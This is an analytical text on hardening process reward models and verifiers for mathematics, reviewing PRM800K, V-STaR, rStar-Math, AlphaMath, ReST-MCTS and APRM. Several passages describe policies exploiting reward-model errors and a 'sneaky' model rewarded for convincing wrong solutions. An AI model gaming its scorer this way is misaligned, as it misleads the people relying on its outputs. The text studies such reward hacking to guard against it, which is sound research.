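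A PRM can avoid this problem if people label the steps in its training solutions. Suppose the policy's correct solutions usually include a line that checks the result, and the scorer learns to reward such lines. Solution D has one, which confirms that 14/35 is 2/5. If Solution D were compared with another wrong solution that also checks its result, the label would not discourage the scorer from rewarding these lines. Marking Solution D's last line as wrong gives the scorer direct evidence that a solution can check its result and still fail.

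Under some conditions, retraining could worsen overoptimisation. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a loop in which the reward model retrains on the current policy's answers. They show that the policy's full incentive combines its current score with the effect of its answers on the next reward model. Standard training ignores that effect. The policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors. In tests with small neural networks, this was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality.

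The reward models of Wolf and colleagues were far smaller than the gold model but still improved, so limited capacity does not make the failure inevitable. Pooling data may have helped, because the theory assumes that the reward model is trained on only the current policy's answers. However, the reward models trained on only the latest data also improved.

A plateau also does not show that the process has settled. Wolf and colleagues describe a stable end point where retraining on the answers that a reward model leads to would produce the same reward model. The known guarantee of reaching it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO does not generally satisfy this, so a fifth or sixth round could still change the curves.

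### Repeating the design with a PRM

The same plan could be used for a PRM and a search budget, with these changes:

| Element | Preference study | PRM study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | General instructions | Mathematics problems with known answers |
| Scorer | One score per answer | Step scores, combined by a fixed rule |
| Source of pressure | Up to 6,000 PPO steps | Up to N samples or beams per problem |
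| Gold reference | Larger reward model | Answer key and an independent judge of the steps |
| New data each round | Pairs written by the latest policy | Wrong solutions that the PRM ranks highest |
| Policy | Trained, then usually reset | Frozen |
| Repeats | Mostly eight seeds | Several PRMs per round, with different seeds |

When developers freeze the policy, they don't have to choose a starting point, and a ruined policy can't spoil the next round. Developers who also train the policy would have to choose one.

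The experiment is manageable in size. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per run on a single Nvidia A100 processor, plus 18 hours for the gold scores. In a PRM version, most of the effort would probably go into labelling steps and sampling enough solutions to reach the peak.

Finding useful mistakes is harder with a frozen policy. After reinforcement learning has pushed a policy towards a flaw, the flaw is common in ordinary samples, so Wolf and colleagues could use the policy's answers without selecting them by score. Suppose a frozen policy makes a particular convincing mistake in one solution out of 10,000. Collecting 1,000 examples would take about 10 million solutions. If reinforcement learning had made the mistake appear in half of all solutions, 2,000 solutions would be enough.

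Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the original policy than best-of-N search does. By the usual formula, 60,000 samples correspond to a KL of about 10, and a KL of 200 would take around 10^87 samples. The collapse in the first round therefore happened far outside the range of any best-of-N search. This does not mean that search is safe, because reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently. But much of what retraining repaired may have been the reward model's lack of training on text that the original policy would almost never write. Best-of-N selects rare solutions from the original policy, and if a PRM was trained on that policy's solutions, its training data may already include most of their features.

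Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the reward model's own score instead of KL. A PRM study could add this plot for each round. It would be less useful for comparing rounds, because retraining can change what a given PRM score means.

The early gains may not carry over either. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons can learn a lot from the next 1,000, but a PRM already trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions would gain little from the extra volume alone. Its first hardening round might look like the third or fourth round here, with a small improvement that eight seeds could barely distinguish from chance. Doubling the number of new labels each round would help show whether a later plateau was due to the method or to each round adding proportionally less data.

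## Retraining on wrong solutions: PRM800K and V-STaR

Two early projects in mathematics retrained a scorer on its policy's wrong solutions. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels, by looking for wrong solutions that their current PRM scored highly. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues introduced V-STaR, which trains an outcome verifier on every solution its policy generates, whether or not it would have fooled the verifier. Their models are long outdated, but both projects published accuracy at many search budgets.

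### Ten generations of human labels

Lightman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write one step per line and used it as the fixed policy throughout PRM800K. In a short first phase, labellers rated several alternative continuations at each step, which was slow and repetitive. The second phase had ten "generations". Each was a hardening round that targeted convincing wrong answers, meaning the wrong solutions that the best PRM so far ranked highest.

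| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels | About 5% | About 95% |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

Most steps labelled in the second phase were correct even though most solutions were wrong, because labellers worked through the correct steps before reaching the first mistake. The PRM therefore also saw many correct steps, which may have helped keep it from becoming too strict. After the researchers discarded quality checks and unfinished work, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

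Solution E reaches 14 through a faulty line, but its final answer is right, so it could not count as a convincing wrong answer. Solutions with right answers entered the second phase only if the researchers added them by hand or the program misgraded them. The ten generations therefore did little to find flawed solutions with right answers, which checking against an answer key also misses.

Some of the selected solutions were also not very convincing. Lightman and colleagues tried selecting the top K wrong solutions for each problem and the top K across all problems. The per-problem rule selects K solutions even for a problem on which the PRM makes no serious mistakes. One second-phase solution in the released data had a PRM score of only about 0.01.

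### The curve after the last generation

Lightman and colleagues tested the finished PRM on 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. With all 1,860 solutions, accuracy was 78.2 per cent for the PRM, 72.4 for an outcome reward model and 69.6 for majority voting. The PRM was ahead at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number increased.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* reports no fall in the PRM's best-of-N accuracy up to 1,860 solutions per problem, so any peak would lie beyond that range. With only 500 test problems, however, a small decline near the end would be hard to see.

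Some individual results at this budget are impressive. On one trigonometry problem, the policy succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts, so a pool of 1,860 would contain about two correct solutions, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. Lightman and colleagues call this example cherry-picked and also show mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The problem asks how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The incorrect solution gives 1/6, based on 5 favourable outcomes out of 30. After Alice's move, however, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, and returning either one works, so the correct answer is 10/30, or 1/3.

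One curve in the study does turn down. When Lightman and colleagues divided the test problems into five groups by how often the policy solved them, the outcome reward model's accuracy on the easiest group fell slightly as the number of samples increased. The PRM held up well on the same solutions.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ten hardening rounds, because the two scorers differed in other ways. The PRM learned from human step labels, while the outcome reward model learned from final answers on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a training set about ten times larger. The step labels alone could explain why the PRM was less likely to give wrong solutions high scores.

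Curves for the PRM after each generation would help, but Lightman and colleagues did not publish any. They mention that going through the training data twice improved performance in the first few generations and mattered less later, so they evidently tested some of the earlier PRMs.

Much of what is needed to draw the missing curves is public, including the test solutions and the labels, which record the generation of each second-phase solution. A researcher could train one PRM on the labels up to each of the ten generations, then use every PRM to rank the same test solutions, of which there are at most 930,000. The policy would be fixed, and the expensive human labelling is already done.

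Such a study would have two weaknesses. First, the selected solutions fooled the original PRMs but might not fool a PRM built on a different language model, so for the new PRM, later generations could be closer to ordinary extra data than to adversarial data. Second, the dataset lacks a set of randomly chosen solutions as large as the second phase, so a later peak could simply reflect more training data.

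### What the selection was worth

Labelling a second large dataset without the selection would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues instead ran a small-scale experiment in which the finished PRM took the place of the human labellers:

1. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 solutions to each problem.
3. They chose some of these for training. Of the chosen solutions, 80 per cent were the highest-scored wrong ones, and the other 20 per cent were the highest-scored of those that remained, right or wrong.
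4. The large PRM labelled the steps, and a new small PRM trained on the labels.
5. They compared its best-of-500 accuracy with that of small PRMs trained on randomly chosen solutions.

They fitted lines to these results and estimated that the selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient, which would make 100 selected solutions per problem worth about 260 random ones. The factor is a rough average, since it would change with the amount of data if the two lines have different slopes.

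The effect on accuracy is less striking. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) described the results with selection as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". The small models' best-of-500 accuracies range from roughly 25 to 60 per cent over a 200-fold range of data. If accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data across that range, 2.6 times as much data would add about 6 percentage points.

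Part of the gain could also come from the proportion of wrong solutions, which the selection rule set, rather than from how convincing they were. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" also doesn't show whether selection moves the peak of a best-of-N curve, because it reports the selected data's benefit only at N = 500. It includes full best-of-N curves for small scorers trained on randomly chosen solutions. Adding a curve for a small PRM trained on selected solutions would have allowed a direct comparison.

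The PRM's performance fell slightly below the trend when it was trained on 200 selected solutions per problem, the largest number tested. "Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that the training data had become less varied, since 200 is a fifth of the pool of 1,000. A developer who wants more convincing mistakes may therefore have to sample far more solutions, not just label more of the existing pool.

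Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selector between iterations on all the data labelled so far, the small-scale version of repeated hardening. The process was unstable, and they could not find out why. The resulting PRMs were no better than those from a single round of selection. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help, but wrote that they had "no concrete evidence to support this claim".

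The estimate of 2.6 therefore describes one round of selection by one weak selector. In his talk, Lightman presented repeated cycles as future work. The large PRM went through ten rounds and performed very well, but no experiment shows how much the later rounds contributed. The failed small-scale attempt is only weak evidence against repeated rounds, because the undiagnosed instability could have come from the training set-up. The researchers noted elsewhere that PRM training was stable only with low learning rates.

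### How V-STaR collects its data

V-STaR extends STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that fine-tunes a language model on its own right solutions and throws the wrong ones away. Hosseini and colleagues keep the wrong solutions to train a verifier. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on the solutions supplied with the dataset and every right solution collected so far. The result is the new policy.
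2. The policy writes 16 solutions to each training problem.
3. A program labels each solution by its final answer, or by running tests if the problem asks for code.
4. The right solutions go into the policy's training data. All the solutions, right and wrong, go into the verifier's training data.

After three iterations, V-STaR trains the verifier on all the solutions collected. The standard version has no verifier until then, so verifier scores cannot affect which wrong solutions enter the data.

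The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. If 10 of the 16 solutions are right and 6 are wrong, they can form up to 60 pairs. The verifier starts as a copy of a language model G, fine-tuned on the dataset's own solutions, and training reduces the loss

−ln σ(r(right) − r(wrong)), where r(y) = β ln[V(y)/G(y)].

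V(y) and G(y) are the probabilities that the verifier and the starting model assign to solution y, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the verifier stays to the starting model. Before training, V equals G, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes Solution A ten times as probable as before and Solution D a tenth as probable, the difference in r is 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49.

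Hosseini and colleagues rank candidate solutions by V(y) itself. Longer solutions tend to have a lower probability because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The ranking may also favour solutions that resemble the model's usual writing. That could give some protection against strange wrong solutions in a large pool, but it could also rank unusual but sound solutions too low.

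### V-STaR's accuracy by iteration and by budget

Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. V-STaR's test accuracy in mathematics was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than that of earlier self-improvement and verification methods.

V-STaR reports accuracy by iteration for programming, on the MBPP benchmark, but not for mathematics. Best-of-64 accuracy rose over all three iterations, and a fourth iteration of both policy and verifier added just 0.3 per cent. That is one or two of the 500 test problems, so it could easily be chance.

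For mathematics, the V-STaR paper compared its method with a version that collected all 48 solutions per problem in a single iteration. It tested the 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K with every number of candidate solutions from 1 to 64. Accuracy levelled off from about 16 candidates, and the gap between the two versions stayed consistent.

A steady gap is weak evidence that the verifier became harder to fool, because the two versions also had different policies. Any gap at a budget of 1 comes entirely from the policy, and the policy could also account for the rest of the gap.

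Hosseini and colleagues also plotted a longer GSM8K curve, using 1,000 solutions per problem. V-STaR clearly beat majority voting up to a budget of 64, after which its lead shrank slightly. They compare this to the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found with their outcome verifier. But the lead could also shrink if majority voting kept improving while V-STaR's accuracy stayed level, so the result is better evidence of a plateau than of a peak.

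A more conventional outcome verifier, trained on the same data as the single-iteration version, did much worse and could not use more than 4 candidates effectively on GSM8K. Training with DPO instead of conventional classification thus extended the useful budget from about 4 candidates to about 16, without new data or hardening.

Soon afterwards, *Generative Verifiers* trained the verifier to write its judgement as text and reported better best-of-N results than DPO verifiers achieved.

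### Mistakes that fool the scorer and mistakes the policy happens to make

V-STaR's iterations are not hardening rounds as defined here, because V-STaR adds wrong solutions to the data even if the verifier would have rejected them. This matters most for rare mistakes. Suppose the policy writes a solution like D once in 300 attempts. The chance of collecting at least one for a given problem is 5 per cent with 16 samples and 15 per cent with 48. In a pool of 1,000, like the one in the PRM800K experiment, it is 96 per cent. A selector that overrates Solution D will also put it near the top of the list for labelling, whereas V-STaR would mix it in with many ordinary mistakes.

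However, V-STaR's data gets somewhat harder as the policy improves. A better policy makes fewer crude mistakes, and Hosseini and colleagues argue that its wrong solutions are more challenging examples for the verifier. Three iterations outperformed one with the same number of samples, which is consistent with this argument, though the extra iterations also produced a better policy.

V-STaR briefly tried using the verifier inside the loop on MBPP. The policy wrote 64 solutions per problem, and V-STaR kept the 8 correct ones that the verifier scored highest, plus wrong ones up to a total of 16. After three iterations, best-of-64 accuracy was 53.2 per cent, which the paper does not consider a substantial gain. This did not test hardening, because the scores selected correct solutions that the verifier already rated highly.

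Selecting solutions by score also makes the data unrepresentative of what the policy normally writes. Lightman and colleagues thought it problematic to train their outcome reward model on PRM800K's solutions alone, because so many were wrong. Training on those solutions plus randomly sampled ones did no better than training on random samples alone. V-STaR keeps all the correct solutions along with wrong ones, so its verifier is less likely to become too strict.

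### What came after

Later PRM projects reduced the need for human labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a tree search to produce over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators. Automatic labels make it easier to retrain a PRM many times, but they also introduce errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses such errors by combining iterative training with a method for correcting labels, using about a million steps labelled from rollouts. Such extra rounds can improve a PRM without a search for solutions that fool it.

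*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also selects which solutions to label. It scores each solution with an ensemble of PRMs and uses thresholds on their uncertainty to decide which ones a language model should label. This doesn't require a known final answer, so it could work for proofs. But if every PRM in the ensemble confidently gives Solution D a high score, the method may leave it out because it detects no uncertainty. PRM800K's rule would put Solution D first because it has a high score and a wrong answer.

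## Four rounds of policy and scorer training with tree search: rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy and a step scorer together for four rounds and, from the third round, used both to search for training data. By contrast, the PRM800K project kept its policy fixed, and V-STaR's standard version did not use its verifier to find new training solutions. *rStar-Math* also tested each round's scorer on one fixed policy, which gives a full column of the cross-round grid at a single search budget.

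### How one round works

Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known final answers, some of them written by GPT-4. They solved these with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and returns more often to the branches that have done well. A round runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several candidates for the next step, each a short explanation with Python code.
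2. An interpreter runs the code of the solution so far, and the search drops any candidate whose code fails.
3. The search chooses one candidate and continues from it until it has a complete solution. One such pass is a rollout.
4. A program checks the final answer. Every step on the path gains 1 point if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong.
5. After all the rollouts, the developers train a new policy on the best right solutions to each problem, and a new scorer on good and bad steps.

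In step 3, the search picks the candidate with the highest value of

q/N + 2√(ln M / N),

where q is the candidate's points, N is the number of rollouts through it, and M is the number through the step before it. The first term favours steps that have led to right answers, and the second favours steps that the search has seldom tried. Suppose the search has made 12 rollouts on the fraction problem.

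| First step | Rollouts | Right, wrong | q/N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator is 3x − 7 | 9 | 7, 2 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| Numerator 2k, denominator 5k | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 2.23 |
| Denominator is 7 − 3x | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 2.15 |

The next rollout explores the unusual opening with 2k and 5k, which a narrow beam search might have dropped permanently. Soon after, the search will try the incorrect reversed subtraction again.

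The code check prevents many algebra and arithmetic slips because the interpreter does the calculating, but it does not show that a step is correct. Solution D, which gives the denominator instead of the numerator, would pass because code that computes 3 × 14 − 7 and prints 35 runs without error.

### The process preference model

The scorer in rStar-Math, a process preference model (PPM), gives each step a score between −1 and 1. Guan and colleagues trained it on comparisons between steps rather than on target scores because values from rollouts are too imprecise to use as exact labels. A step that succeeded in 9 of 16 rollouts may be no better than one that succeeded in 8, but a step that succeeded in 14 is almost certainly better than one that succeeded in 2.

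For each step, rStar-Math selects the two highest-valued candidates that led to a right answer and the two lowest-valued candidates that led to a wrong one, all continuing the same partial solution. Pairing each good step with each bad one gives four pairs. Training uses a loss of the same form as V-STaR's, which pushes the good step's score above the bad one's. For the last step, it compares whole solutions, as V-STaR does, because candidates with identical earlier steps rarely give different final answers.

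Guan and colleagues also used the final round's data to train a scorer to predict the rollout values directly. With the same policy and tree search, it reached 88.2 per cent on MATH and 62.9 per cent on OlympiadBench, compared with 89.4 and 65.3 for the PPM. The difference on MATH is six of 500 problems, which is weak evidence by itself, but the PPM was ahead on all seven benchmarks.

### What changed from round to round

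| Round | Policy that wrote the solutions | Scorer in the search | Rollouts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236 billion parameters | None | 8 |
| 2 | First trained policy, 7 billion parameters | None | 16 |
| 3 | Second trained policy | Second PPM | 16 |
| 4 | Third trained policy | Third PPM | 16, rising to 64 and then 128 on unsolved problems |

The first round used a large existing model to get started. It also produced a PPM, but Guan and colleagues did not use it in the second round's search because they considered the values from so few rollouts unreliable. From the third round, the PPM supplied each step's starting q value, which the rollouts then updated.

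rStar-Math trained every policy from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the previous round's policy. However, each process preference model (PPM) began as a copy of a trained policy, so the later PPMs may have had a better starting point as well as better data.

The next table shows the share of the 747,000 problems that each round's search solved and the test accuracy of the models trained in that round. "With search" means that the PPM guided the tree search and then picked the best of 8 complete solutions, which the paper calls trajectories.

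| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | OlympiadBench, policy alone | OlympiadBench, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 34.7% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 39.0% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 44.1% | 61.6% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 47.1% | 65.3% |

The policy alone improved fairly steadily, by 2 to 5 points per round on these two benchmarks. Accuracy with search jumped in the second round and rose much more slowly after that. Both the policy and the PPM changed every round, so these figures correspond to the diagonal of a cross-round grid.

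### Four scorers on one policy

To separate the scorer's effect from the policy's, Guan and colleagues paired the process preference model (PPM) from every round with the first round's policy. They used 16 search trajectories on the American competitions AIME and AMC, and 8 on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First PPM | Second PPM | Third PPM | Fourth PPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.2% | 84.1% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
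| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 52.7% | 59.5% | 61.5% |
| College Math | 45.4% | 54.2% | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| GSM8K | 90.9% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 60.3% | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| Average gain over the previous PPM | | 12.0 points | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |

Retraining produced a better scorer. With the policy held fixed, replacing the first PPM with the fourth raised average accuracy across the seven benchmarks by 17.6 points. When the policy changed too, the gain was 21.7 points, so the PPM accounts for about four fifths of the improvement by this measure. The share might differ if the fourth policy were held fixed instead, but *rStar-Math* does not report results for the first PPM with any later policy.

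The results also show no sign that later PPMs got worse at scoring the first policy's solutions. The third and fourth PPMs were trained on solutions from later policies, but they still did at least as well as the second on every benchmark.

Most of the gain, 12 points, came between the first and second PPMs. The first learned from another model's solutions, with 8 rollouts per problem. The second learned from solutions by the policy used in this test, with twice as many rollouts. The gain therefore probably reflects better labels and more relevant data, and has little to do with repeated retraining itself.

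The gains from the third and fourth PPMs better indicate how much another round helps. Some are too small to interpret separately. On MATH, the gains of 1.1 and 1.8 points are about six and nine problems out of 500. If the two PPMs being compared give different results on a tenth of the problems, the standard error is about 1.4 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the fourth PPM's 10-point gain there is three problems. Without AIME and AMC, the average gains are 2.7 and 1.3 points. Still, accuracy rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons and stayed level in the other, so the small improvements are probably real overall.

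The experiment has no control PPM trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Later rounds covered more problems, particularly hard ones, which could have improved the PPM even if the earlier scorer had played no part in finding the solutions.

### Why these gains do not locate a peak

The fixed-policy results use one budget per benchmark, so a rise in accuracy shows only that the new curve is higher at that budget. The curve could still peak where the old one did. The figures below for 64 and 512 trajectories are invented, and those for 8 are rounded from the second and fourth PPMs' MATH results.

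| Scorer | 8 trajectories | 64 trajectories | 512 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second PPM | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| Fourth PPM, if the peak moved | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| Fourth PPM, if the peak did not move | 87% | 85% | 81% |

In both cases, retraining raises accuracy by 3 points at 8 trajectories. In one case a much larger search now improves accuracy further, while in the other it still lowers accuracy.

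*rStar-Math* plots accuracy against search budget only for the finished system. The curves cover four benchmarks and run from a single solution written by the policy to 64 trajectories. Near 64, accuracy levelled off or rose slowly on MATH, AIME and OlympiadBench, but was still rising steadily on College Math.

| Benchmark | 8 trajectories (16 for AIME) | 64 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 89.4% | 90.0% |
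| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| College Math | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Guan and colleagues also used the final PPM with three other policies, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on the fourth round's solutions. Across the four policies and seven benchmarks, increasing the number of trajectories to 64 raised accuracy in 26 of 28 cases and left it unchanged in two. The cases are not independent, because they share one PPM and the same test problems, but they still make a sizeable fall in accuracy before 64 trajectories unlikely. Any peak for the final system is censored at 64.

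If accuracy with the second PPM also kept rising up to 64 trajectories, the finished system's curve is not evidence of a change. A useful test would be to run the first round's policy with each of the four PPMs at 1, 4, 16 and 64 trajectories, and with more trajectories if none of the curves had turned down.

The number of trajectories also understates how strongly the search optimises against the PPM. At test time, the policy proposes 32 candidates at each step and the PPM scores them all. In a ten-step trajectory, the PPM therefore scores at least 320 candidate steps and could overrate any of them, whereas in best-of-N with 64 samples it chooses among 64 complete solutions. Generating one MATH trajectory takes about 5,500 tokens on average, so generating 64 takes about 350,000.

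### More rollouts in the last round

In the fourth round, the share of Olympiad-level training problems solved rose from 62.2 to 80.6 per cent. The retrained models may not account for all of this gain, because Guan and colleagues also searched much harder on the problems that remained unsolved after the third round. They raised the number of rollouts from 16 to 64 and then 128, doubled the candidates per step to 16, and built more than one tree per problem.

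More search would have solved extra problems without any retraining. Suppose a rollout solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time. If rollouts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 15 per cent with 16 rollouts and 72 per cent with 128. Tree search uses earlier rollouts to guide later ones, so the true figures would differ, but the extra search could easily explain the whole increase.

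The same change affects the fourth PPM, because the extra search supplied some of its training data. Its average gain of 2.4 points could come from better models in the search, from extra solutions to hard problems, or from both. Two further runs would help to separate them:

- a fourth round limited to the third round's search settings;
- a repeat of the third round, with its original models and the larger search.

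Of the four rounds, only the second and third used the same basic number of rollouts. The share of problems solved rose from 66.6 per cent in the second round to 77.9 per cent in the third, but the third round introduced both a new policy and a PPM to guide the search, so even this comparison can't separate their effects.

The extra rollouts also lengthened data generation in the last round to a week, compared with three days for the second or third round on the same 60 processors. Afterwards, the developers read 20 of the unsolved problems and found that 19 had a wrong answer in the key, so they ran no further rounds.

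Wrong answer keys are a risk in heavy search because, with enough rollouts, some solution may match the wrong answer and count as a success. Guan and colleagues reduced this risk by removing synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the solutions matched the key. This rule probably also discards some valid but difficult problems.

### AlphaMath and ReST-MCTS

Two earlier loops also trained a policy and a scorer on tree search results. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds on 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with the policy and scorer as two output layers of one network. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) used separate models and ran two rounds, starting from three different policies. Its scorer's target value rises towards 1 as a correct solution nears completion, so the target reflects progress as well as correctness.

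| Loop and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMath, MATH training problems solved | – | 83.9% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
| ReST-MCTS, LLaMA-3-8B policy on MATH | 20.8% | 31.4% | 34.3% | – |
| ReST-MCTS, Mistral-7B policy on MATH | 29.3% | 31.1% | 24.4% | – |
| ReST-MCTS, SciGLM-6B policy on MATH | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.9% | – |

The AlphaMath row shows coverage, since a problem counts as solved if any path in ten search trees reaches the right answer. Coverage can be a poor guide to test accuracy. With LLaMA-3 as the base model, AlphaMath solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH training problems in the third round, almost as many as with its main base model, DeepSeekMath. On the test set, however, the resulting policy scored 36.8 per cent with LLaMA-3 and 53.6 per cent with DeepSeekMath. The same caution applies to the rising share of problems solved in rStar-Math.

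Chen and colleagues stopped after the third round because overall test accuracy rose only slightly, and accuracy on easier problems fell. Either an overly strict scorer or a worse policy could have caused that fall, and the two shared most of their weights.

AlphaMath also shows a possible peak in accuracy. With the final models, beam search reached 62.8 per cent on MATH with 1 beam, 64.7 with 2, 66.3 with 3 and 66.0 with 5. The final drop is about 16 of the test set's 5,000 problems and could well be chance. Chen and colleagues also plotted test accuracy for every round under several search methods and found that it generally improved with more training, though each round's results reflect both a new policy and a new scorer.

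In ReST-MCTS, two of the three policies ended below their starting accuracy on MATH, although all three improved on average across MATH and two other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also plotted search accuracy on MATH against the number of generated tokens for more than one round, which is more useful for locating a peak. After the first round, their search did not beat majority voting at every budget. After further training, it generally beat majority voting, reaching 48.5 per cent compared with 42.5 per cent for voting.

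These are curves by round and by budget, which rStar-Math lacks, but the policy changed along with the scorer, so they cover only the diagonal of the grid. The search method could also hide a peak. In the standard set-up, the search stops as soon as the scorer rates a partial solution at 0.9 or more. If it reaches a wrong solution that scores this high early on, raising the budget changes nothing for that problem.

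### Wrong solutions as a by-product

In all three loops, the policy learns only from solutions that reach the right answer and is not trained to fool the scorer. The sneaky model of Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, was rewarded for producing convincing wrong ones. Hard negatives, meaning wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly, are a by-product of the search. The scorer guides the search to devote more rollouts to highly rated steps, some of which lead to wrong answers.

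The rule for choosing training examples in rStar-Math may then leave out the most useful ones. Suppose three wrong steps continue the same partial solution, and all four rollouts through each step end in a wrong answer. The current PPM supplied each step's initial Q-value.

| Step | PPM's score | Value after four failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | (0.9 − 4)/4 = −0.78 |
| Second | −0.5 | (−0.5 − 4)/4 = −1.13 |
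| Third | −0.8 | (−0.8 − 4)/4 = −1.20 |

The rule uses the two steps with the lowest values as bad examples, so it selects the second and third, which the PPM already scored low, and leaves out the first, the only one that the PPM overrated. PRM800K's rule for selecting wrong solutions instead favoured overrated ones.

AlphaMath sampled up to four wrong solutions per problem at random, which neither favours nor avoids convincing ones. ReST-MCTS took its training values from steps on or next to a path that reached the right answer. These could include the step where Solution D goes wrong, if another branch of the same tree reached the right answer. Problems with no correct solution contributed no training values.

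The supply of wrong solutions also shrinks as the policy improves. rStar-Math gets no training pairs from a problem when every solution to it is right, and by its third round AlphaMath could solve nearly all of its training problems. AlphaMath's scorer still made serious errors on new problems. On the test set, the values that Chen and colleagues obtained for wrong solutions clustered near −1 and near 1, and the scorer had mistaken those near 1 for right solutions.

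## Training against a generator of errors: APRM and the self-play critic

The tree searches in the previous loops produced convincing wrong steps only as a by-product. Two projects from 2025 trained a second language model to write such steps on purpose. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes APRM, a method that trains a PRM against a generator of errors. The self-play critic (SPC) is trained in a similar way, but it explains its verdicts in words. Neither project measured accuracy at a range of search budgets, so their results can't show where accuracy peaks. They do show how errors change when training rewards a model for making them, and how a scorer responds.

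### The game in APRM

The generator and the PRM both start from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The generator takes one correct step from a reference solution in the MATH training set and rewrites it. A program called the oracle labels the new step as wrong or not, and the PRM judges the step without access to that label.

| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
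| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a rewritten step is wrong with probability p, and the PRM accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The generator's expected reward is then pf − (1 − p). If the PRM accepts a quarter of the wrong steps, the rewrite has to be wrong more than 80 per cent of the time for the expected reward to be positive. The rewards therefore favour steps that the oracle will clearly label as wrong. That helps keep the labels clean, but it discourages borderline steps, which the PRM might accept more often.

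The two models take turns training, each taking five gradient steps while the other stays frozen. Half of the PRM's training data is reference steps, and the other half is errors from current and past versions of the generator. The past errors are included so that the PRM keeps catching mistakes it has already learned to detect, much as pooling data from all rounds helped the reward models of Wolf and colleagues.

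The turns are far shorter than any hardening round described so far. A full run lasts 5,000 training steps, so the models switch turns about 1,000 times if each training step is one gradient step. To plot curves by round, a researcher would have to save copies of the PRM at intervals and treat each copy as a round.

The reference steps should also keep the PRM from rejecting everything. But they come from one written solution per problem, so they do little to stop it from rejecting sound steps that follow a different approach, such as starting the fraction problem by writing the numerator as 2k and the denominator as 5k.

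### How the oracle decides

The oracle first checks that the rewritten step is a plausible variant of the reference step:

- Its length is between half and twice that of the reference.
- Its sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, has a cosine similarity to the reference of between 0.5 and 0.9.
- The edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, is at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.
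- The two steps are not identical.

It then looks for a mathematical difference. Where it can, it turns both steps into symbolic expressions, simplifies and compares them, and also compares their values at test points. Other checks look for illegal operations such as division by zero, theorems whose conditions do not hold, inconsistent units, and variables that change meaning. No language model takes part in the decision.

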